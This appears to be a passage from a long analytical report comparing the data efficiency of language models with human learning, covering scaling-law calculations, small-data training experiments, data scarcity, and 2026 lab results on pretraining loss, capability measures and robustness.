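Dwarkesh Patel starts from the same hourly rate and arrives at about 200 million tokens in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026. He puts the training data of the most capable models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens:

- 20 trillion / 200 million = 100,000
- 200 trillion / 200 million = 1,000,000

The lower figure is better documented. Developers of openly available models have reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of 75,000 to 200,000, while the leading labs keep their totals secret.

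The ratio compares how much text each learner takes in, but people and models end up with different skills. A model that has read 20 trillion tokens can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which no human can do. Nobody knows how much less text a model would need to match one educated adult, so the ratio may overstate the gap considerably. But models still do badly at physical skills after seeing far more examples than a person ever would. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

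### Evolution and the senses

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. It responds to earlier writers, including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. It does not discuss Patel's essay, which a reader soon brought up as a counterargument.

One common objection is that evolution was a very long training run, and people inherit its results. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold those results. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. At two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, the genome is actually under 1 gigabyte, which makes his point a little stronger. He thinks evolution found good settings and loss functions for the brain, and that the equivalent of training still happens within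 a lifetime.

The LessWrong post mostly agrees. It says that crediting "evolution" doesn't answer the question unless someone can name what the genome supplies, and it suggests inherited drives such as curiosity. Its best evidence comes from video games in which rewards are rare. Agents that also received a reward for finding something new beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. This is encouraging for Flapping Airplanes because a loss function small enough to fit in a genome might also be short enough for a researcher to write down.

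The two sides disagree more about the senses. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sights, sounds and other sensations count, which would cut the gap to somewhere between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. The LessWrong post counts bits instead. It corrects an estimate by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, using measurements of how much information nerve cells in the retina transmit:

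- a child's visual input to age 12: 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- a large text corpus: 4 × 10¹³ tokens × 4 bits per token ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

By this count, the child has received about 15 times more information than the model. Both estimates can be right only if one of Patel's sensory tokens represents roughly 24,000 bits, compared with about 4 for a text token. Much of what a child sees is also repetitive, as the post acknowledges. A child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour receives billions of bits but learns very little.

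Patel answers that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, though he gives no count for signed conversation. Byrnes makes a similar argument in a comment on the LessWrong post and includes deafblind people. He recalls, without checking, that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual.

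The comparison with blind people is a good argument against explaining intelligence by the sheer quantity of sensory input, but it does not restore the founders' ratio. If Byrnes's figure is right, a blind child still receives up to about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, or roughly one-seventh of the text corpus. The post's author thinks the other senses together might carry as much information as vision, in which case the blind child would still have received far more data than the model. A gap of 100,000 requires assuming that nearly all the remaining touch, sound and movement teaches a child nothing of general use. Patel may believe that, but the comparison doesn't establish it.

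### Early learning and later learning

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems have needed many millions of miles. Patel calculates that even if a teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, self-driving companies have used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The LessWrong post replies that people who learn to drive in a few dozen hours are building on almost two decades of general training.

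A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, which the post describes, shows that part of what looks like fast learning in people is knowledge they already had. The researchers took a simple platform game and disguised familiar objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. When they hid the main objects' visual cues together, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under 2. A learning program without that prior knowledge did about as well with most of the disguises as without them.

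Models also learn faster once they know a lot. After pretraining, a large model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its instructions, without changing its parameters. But acquiring that ability takes a lot of data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on at most 100 million words could not do it reliably, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. Even 2.5 billion tokens is more than ten times the language in Patel's estimate of an upbringing. Pretrained models therefore look efficient at later learning, but they still need far more language than people do to reach that point.

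The fairest test would give people and models similar backgrounds and then compare how quickly they learn something new. Patel thinks models would still learn more slowly. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Yet labs hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading guides for models already trained on much of the internet. During reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice. This is Patel's best argument, because neither evolution nor childhood explains the gap. But he infers the gap from the labs' hiring and training practices rather than measuring it. The labs may buy more examples than they need because a slightly better model is worth so much to them.

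Byrnes proposed a similar test for driving. A general learning algorithm would spend 18 simulated years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, then have to drive as well as a person after 30 hours in a car. He argued that no known algorithm could do this, because otherwise somebody would have used it instead of the much harder approaches Waymo and Tesla took. The post's author partly agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer.

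EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and practices inside it. With about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15. It failed badly on some of the others, scoring 100 points on *Private Eye*, where people score about 70,000. Byrnes objected to counting only the real play. If a program plays 100 real games of chess and 40 million imagined ones, he would want to know about the 40 million when comparing it with a person. But imagined practice is as useful as any other method for a company trying to save scarce data, provided the company can pay for the computing.

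### What larger models could save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and guesses that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. The LessWrong post uses 150 trillion synapses and treats the difference in size as part of the reason people need less data. Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, but the Chinchilla formula can show how much less data a model might need if it were larger and nothing else changed.

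Start with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. In the 2022 version of the formula, its limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.163. If the number of parameters grows without limit, the first penalty disappears. The model can then use less data until the second penalty has grown to equal the old total:

410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.246

D ≈ 320 billion tokens

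An infinitely large model would therefore need about 4.4 times less data than Chinchilla to reach the same loss. The corrected 2024 formula gives 190 billion tokens, or 7.4 times less.

Patel estimates the limit at about 10. His figure is higher mainly because he assumes a model that divides its compute optimally. In such a model, the size penalty equals the data penalty multiplied by β/α, where α is the exponent for size and β the exponent for data. The saving from unlimited parameters is then the same at every scale:

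saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 with the 2022 exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, and 7.1 with the 2024 exponents. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla was somewhat too large for its data, so making it even larger would have helped less.

A small model trained on a very large amount of text has much more to gain. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains that developers often make such models because they cost less to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a saving of about 58 times with the 2022 formula and 175 times with the 2024 one. This supports the LessWrong post's point about self-driving cars, whose onboard computers have room only for small models. It applies less to the largest language models. If Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters is right and such a model trains on 100 trillion tokens, it is already close to the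 optimal ratio, so the limit of 7 to 9 applies.

For an infinitely large model that has read only a person's 200 million tokens, the 2024 version of the formula predicts a loss of about 3.73, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. Such a model would typically give the right token a probability of 2.4 percent, while Chinchilla would give it 13.9 percent. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, and for text his conclusion is hard to avoid.

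But DeepMind fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters, mostly trained on each piece of text only once. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the formula fits poorly when large models are trained many times on a small body of text. It implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size, but in their experiments extra data helped large models more than small ones. The exact limit is therefore uncertain, though it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 to account for the founders' estimate.

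### Experiments with a person's worth of text

Researchers have directly tested how much a model can learn from a small amount of text. In the most thorough of these experiments, *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low they could push the loss by training on 200 million tokens of web text if compute were unlimited. Coincidentally, that is about as many tokens as Patel estimates a person takes in while growing up.

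The usual approach was to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both helped at first, then made the model overfit, meaning that it memorized the training text and got worse at predicting anything else. The best loss this way was 3.75, very close to what the formula predicts for an infinitely large model, although the match is partly luck because the text and tokens differ. The Stanford team then made two changes:

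1. They strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling parameters toward zero and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43.
2. They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit gave an estimated loss of 3.17.

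The ordinary approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17, but that figure depends on several extrapolations to infinity. The best system the team actually built, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the ordinary approach would with 3.75 times as much text. The team could also train a single model on text generated by an ensemble of eight and keep 83 percent of the improvement, so the finished product need not take much computing power to run.

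Their largest gain came from giving a model that Meta had already pretrained further training on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens got 39.2. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Some of it came from correcting poor settings in the original recipe. Changing the number of examples the model processed at a time alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5.

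Two studies from 2026 added smaller gains. Xu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies with random words hidden, which makes a model less likely to rely on accidental details. This improved the models as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model produce up to 32 new passages from each document. Adding ordinary rephrasings helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document and inserting explanations of how one part led to the next raised that figure to 1.80. But Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote the passages, and it had learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The team gives reasons to think the gain doesn't depend entirely on Llama's knowledge, but the experiment doesn't cleanly show what a model can learn from 200 million tokens.

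| Method | Real training text | Worth how many times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.29 (extrapolated) |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 200 million tokens | 5.17 (extrapolated); 3.75 (measured) |
| Hidden words | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3 |
| Generated passages | 200 million tokens | 1.80 |
| Ensembling in later mathematics training | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 |

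If the three separate gains for ordinary text combined perfectly, they would multiply to 5.17 × 1.3 × 1.80 ≈ 12. Entrants to NanoGPT Slowrun, a public benchmark that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited compute, have achieved a cumulative gain of about 13. Asher Spector's target of a thousandfold gain is about 80 times either figure, and the founders' lower estimate of human efficiency is about 8,000 times either. Reaching Spector's target would take four or five independent advances as large as Kim's 5.17, and reaching the lower human estimate would take seven.

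The gains may also shrink at the labs' scale. Kim's team tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the advantage would persist beyond that. But in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text. They found that extra compute becomes a worse substitute for data as models grow and data becomes more plentiful. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

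A larger test, described in the LessWrong post, is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it had read, then added its output to the training text. For models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens, this produced up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more distinct text would have produced. Gains have been larger on narrow tasks. Dreamer 4, a system that learns a simulation of the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practices inside it, outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times more data.

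### What BabyLM tests

The BabyLM Challenge asks researchers to train a model on 100 million words or fewer, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. It also has a 10-million-word track. In 2025 the organizers also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the text, partly because no child hears the same sentence hundreds of times. Charpentier and colleagues report that entries beat the organizers' baselines only in the 10-million-word track and in a new track where models learn from a teacher model's feedback.

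Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text, but changes to the training objective or the architecture worked better. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the smaller track learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide during training. The successful approaches came more from engineering than from child development, which is a useful warning for a company that hopes to borrow from biology. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest round, extends the contest to more languages.

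BabyLM scores can't be converted into a multiple of data efficiency, but they give some evidence about which skills need so much text. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first round that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way people do. The gap between models and people in how much data they need may therefore be small for grammar. The trillions of extra tokens seem to go mostly toward facts, specialized skills and the ability to learn from examples. Index's statement that people learn "language and reasoning" from very little data therefore combines an easier problem, language, with a much harder one, reasoning.

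### Whether the data is running out

Cahn's version of the argument depends on a shortage of data, and he writes that the internet's supply has run out. The best-known estimate is more cautious. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

Kim's 2025 study cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3 percent a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the data, so a developer that used 40 trillion tokens this year would reach 300 trillion in about three years. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text. Four passes would make 300 trillion tokens nearly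 as useful as 1,200 trillion and postpone the limit by another two years.

These dates assume that all 300 trillion tokens are worth training on, and a lab that rejects most web pages as junk would run out sooner. But the estimate leaves out private records, and a lab that uses more of its compute for reinforcement learning needs less new text. Researchers in 2026 still describe the shortage as arriving. Qin and colleagues write that pretraining is "increasingly entering" it, and Xu and colleagues write that pretraining is "likely to enter" it. Cahn's claim is therefore premature if he means that no unused text remains, but reasonable if he means that labs can't keep doubling their supply for long.

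Labs can also make data. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to do this, because the model's own correct attempts become its training examples. The supply of data then grows with compute, at least in mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check the answer. But the model must already have some chance of getting the answer right, or it will have no correct attempts to learn from. Patel says this is why labs also need so many worked examples from experts, and supplying them has become a business worth billions of dollars a year.

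Patel also thinks that data explains why open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't see the lab's settings and training tricks. If those tricks were driving most of the progress, catching up should be harder. His explanation is plausible, though researchers also change jobs and publish some of their methods. If he's right, data, one of the terms in GV's equation, has contributed more to progress than GV's complaint about dogma suggests.

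### When inefficiency matters

Patel compares current models to a person who has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Training such a person would make no sense, but a lab only has to train a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. He expects this to work for common office tasks and less well for jobs that regularly bring up unfamiliar problems. For those jobs, the labs' answer is to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve data efficiency. In June, Patel left open whether they could, and he has since changed his mind about how soon AI will match human researchers.

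The LessWrong post makes a stronger version of this argument. Its author thinks models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate a great deal of work quickly, because each additional copy of a trained model needs only the computing power to run it.

Inefficiency matters more in the data-poor fields that the founders hope to serve. Robotics examples are hard to collect because real machines are slow and can break. A company with few records has a similar problem, but it wouldn't need models as efficient as people. If a task now takes 100,000 examples and the company has 1,000, a hundredfold improvement would be enough. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, has set a hundredfold improvement as the target for his startup Core Automation, The Decoder reports. He also wants its models to keep learning from experience after training, and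 says he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there.

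## What the large labs' results of 2026 say about scale and research

Within weeks of GV's essay, OpenAI began releasing models with much better pretraining than their predecessors. The size of the improvement became public on 22 November, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). That record is the best public evidence on two of GV's claims, that the labs' thinking has stagnated and that the next leap won't come from a bigger cluster. Some of the best evidence on GV's claim that models lack human robustness comes from Google's own researchers.

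### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki wanted to persuade AI developers to adopt loss as a common measure, not to answer critics of scaling. Each developer could then set limits and not cross them until it understood its models well enough. He acknowledged that competitors would see from the figures where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It tested each model after pretraining and before any later stage. Pachocki reports "log-perplexity", another name for pretraining loss. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of his post. The last column converts each loss into e^−loss, the probability that the model typically gave the right token.

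| Loss | Model or forecast | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 50–51% |

These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97, but the comparison means little because code is more predictable than ordinary text and model developers split text into tokens differently.

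For most of the period the loss hardly moved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 did about as well on this measure as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. GV therefore had a point about pretraining in January, although it could not have seen these figures. But OpenAI's products improved enormously over the same years through a change of method, which is hard to reconcile with a "stagnation of philosophy".

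### METR's calculation

METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two days after Pachocki's post, its researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The breakpoint fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it:

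0.156 / 0.022 ≈ 7.1

A year of progress at the new rate would have taken seven years at the old one. METR has since estimated that the new rate is about four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

The old rate is an average over a few months that produced nearly all the early progress and years in which OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, while the fitted line falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026. The sevenfold figure therefore mostly compares 2026 with the slow years.

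Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, as Cotra and colleagues note, because each further fall in loss takes a larger multiplication of compute than the last. A rough calculation shows how much would have had to change. Suppose loss follows a power law in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods and data. Around any given loss, the speed of the decline is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a lab has to raise that factor to the seventh power:

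- growth of 4 times a year would have to become 4⁷ ≈ 16,000 times a year
- growth of 1.5 times a year would have to become 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 times a year

Only the second is possible. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and better data, better methods and a larger share of the chips for pretraining could supply the remaining factor of six. The acceleration is therefore puzzling if OpenAI had been steadily scaling up its pretraining until 2026, but much less so if that scaling had stalled.

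The measurement has weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. He also passes on a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 5 percent higher, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the longer tokens could have hidden about two years of progress at the old rate and made the progress in 2026 look more abrupt than it was.

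A model trained on more code will also do better on a test made of code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions choosing how much code to include in the training data as an example of the "fairly boring work" that may produce some of the gains.

### Compute, data or new methods

Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the improvement came from extra compute. Cotra and colleagues also discuss what further data would help interpret the trend.

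The most specific explanation comes from gw (2026), a pseudonymous critic of their analysis, in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. By this account, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it released a model internally called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had far more chips than it had been able to use well, and could train several larger models in quick succession. The timing is plausible, since five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months.

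gw offers this as the explanation for others to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out. It draws on public remarks and guesswork, but it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall. It also goes against GV in an interesting way. OpenAI's researchers would have been working on the problem throughout the period when GV thought the labs had stopped thinking, and they would have needed both the research and the larger cluster to get the result.

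Anthropic's figures are compatible with this account. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was flat. A general breakthrough in pretraining that reached every lab at the same time would probably have produced a clearer break at Anthropic. However, the two companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

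In September, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations of compute, six years of better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better recipes. The 2019 recipe already used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the move to transformers, the largest single improvement Gundlach's team had measured.

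That seems to favor data, one of the terms in GV's equation, over the new approaches GV wants. But Patel and Han warn against dismissing the work on recipes. As models and clusters grow, training tends to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research on model design has gone into preventing this. Its main value was making larger amounts of compute usable. Better data may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text that would waste a small model's capacity. Many of the successful approaches worked because they let developers use a bigger cluster, though GV presents a "bigger cluster" and a "different approach" as alternatives.

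Small companies also made progress on efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the startup matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and beat every open base model on loss. Magic made these measurements itself and did not include the leading closed models in the comparison. Still, this is the best evidence from 2026 for GV's belief that a small team can find something valuable in pretraining. Magic did so by improving the standard approach, and says it turned to efficiency because it doesn't have 100,000 chips "yet".

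### Progress that loss leaves out

Loss measures only part of the labs' progress. Researchers at METR noted on 5 December that two broad measures of capability show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. One of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Techkoll, the researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on an answer. Reasoning training improves that skill but barely changes a model's loss, so a lab can improve quickly on one measure and not on the other.

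Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about his own company. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which at large scale brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Kaplan, one of the founders of the scaling laws, was publicly warning against treating the loss they predict as a full measure of progress, which people who believe in GV's equation would not do.

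Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that about half of open models' progress came from outside pretraining. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open frontier as a whole, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

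Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, at about the time reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with recent additions. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Others have credited AI coding assistants for Anthropic's doubling, but nostalgebraist thinks it may have come from large-scale reasoning training, as OpenAI's did a year earlier. If so, the sharpest rise in capability at both companies came from a new method, which they developed without abandoning language models.

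### Google DeepMind on its own progress

In October, Google DeepMind attributed its new model Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and more organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had otherwise risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its research.

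This is the most direct statement from any large lab that extra compute helped lift a model above the trend, which counts against GV's prediction. It also suits Alphabet, which is spending heavily on data centers and chips. DeepMind didn't break down "organizational investment," which could cover anything from hiring to a better way of running experiments, and could include a new training method.

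Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different emphasis in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have been referring to later models than the October account did, or using a looser definition of a speed-up. AI that does research would complicate GV's argument, because it could produce the new ideas that GV thinks the labs lack, and the labs with the most chips could run the most copies of it.

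### A proof in October

OpenAI's models produced the clearest candidate for a leap on 18 October, when they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A wave can form a very high peak at one instant, but the peak soon spreads out, and the conjecture specifies how much better behaved the wave is when averaged over a short time. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension: Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

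GV never defined "leap", but solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 35 years should count as one. One of the major labs did so nine months after GV wrote.

Little is public about how OpenAI trained the model behind the proof. Pachocki gave a loss of 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If that was the same model or a related one, the figure gives a rough idea of the quality of the proof model's pretraining. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pretraining, produced another of OpenAI's mathematical results, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

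The first model in that family, GPT-6 Astra, was OpenAI's largest training run ever, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* by Vellum, a company that sells tools for building with AI. Vellum says the run used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas and that earlier OpenAI models supervised it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model follow human intentions), but gives no figures for parameters, training text or compute.

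If the October model resembled Astra, GV's prediction that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster" was wrong, taken literally, since OpenAI used its biggest cluster. GV could still reply that the research made the difference. OpenAI's account is consistent with that reply, but not with "a different approach altogether", because pretraining and reinforcement learning are the approach GV was criticizing. Mathematics is also the field where that approach should work best, because a program can check the answers. Flapping Airplanes can't infer much from the result about fields where data is scarce, such as robotics.

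### Patel's change of mind

Sequoia had cited Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Sutton and Karpathy in its case for Flapping Airplanes, but that autumn Patel came to expect much faster AI progress. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

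Patel starts from the very fast progress of models in mathematics and other fields where a program can verify the answer. He came to think that much of AI research is similar, because a researcher can train a model with some change and measure whether it improved. Once AI does this research as well as people, he expects many years of progress in a single year. He thinks this process has begun, and points to an assessment by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. His September experiment with Han fits the argument. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

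Patel maintained his criticism of how models learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published 11 days later, he recalled that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he had changed his mind about who will fix the problem and how soon. If he is right, Flapping Airplanes has identified a real weakness but is racing automated researchers at companies with far more compute.

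Patel's change of mind does not undermine Sequoia's case, because Cahn was citing what Patel's guests had said. But Cahn wants research projects that may take 5 to 10 years, and if Patel's new timetable is right, most of them would finish too late to matter.

Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted two weeks after his essay, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion of progress that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which would leave ample time for a ten-year project.

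### Robustness and easy questions

GV complains that models lack human "fluidity, efficiency, and robustness", but one of the year's results goes directly against the complaint about efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, while OpenAI's previous leading model scored 7.8, although OpenAI changed two settings for the new run. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the foundation behind the test. This suggests that a trained model can learn a new puzzle about as quickly as a person. But Astra first had to absorb an immense amount of data, and the puzzles are much simpler than an unfamiliar job.

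Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure it examined except WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. Sutskever similarly suspected in 2025 that developers choose training problems resembling the tests they want to do well on.

The best test of robustness came from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave each model repeated tries.

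The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly's team gave credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. The top five could solve every family of questions when allowed several tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

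Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that answers 97 percent of questions correctly, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 percent of the time. People make careless mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much lower standard than completing them every time.

The researchers also chose starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had failed at least once in four tries, and where failure would look absurd to a person. Models will therefore score lower on this exam than on easy questions in general. The exam can show that absurd failures still happen, but not how often users will encounter them.

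With those allowances, the results support GV's complaint in a weaker form. The best models of November 2026 were still unreliable on tasks most people would expect them always to get right, and an error rate of a few percent is a serious problem for a company that wants to automate thousands of steps without supervision. But the gap was far smaller for the strongest models than for the weakest, which met the consistency standard on only 18.6 percent of families. The labs' existing methods have been making models more robust, whether through size, data or later training.

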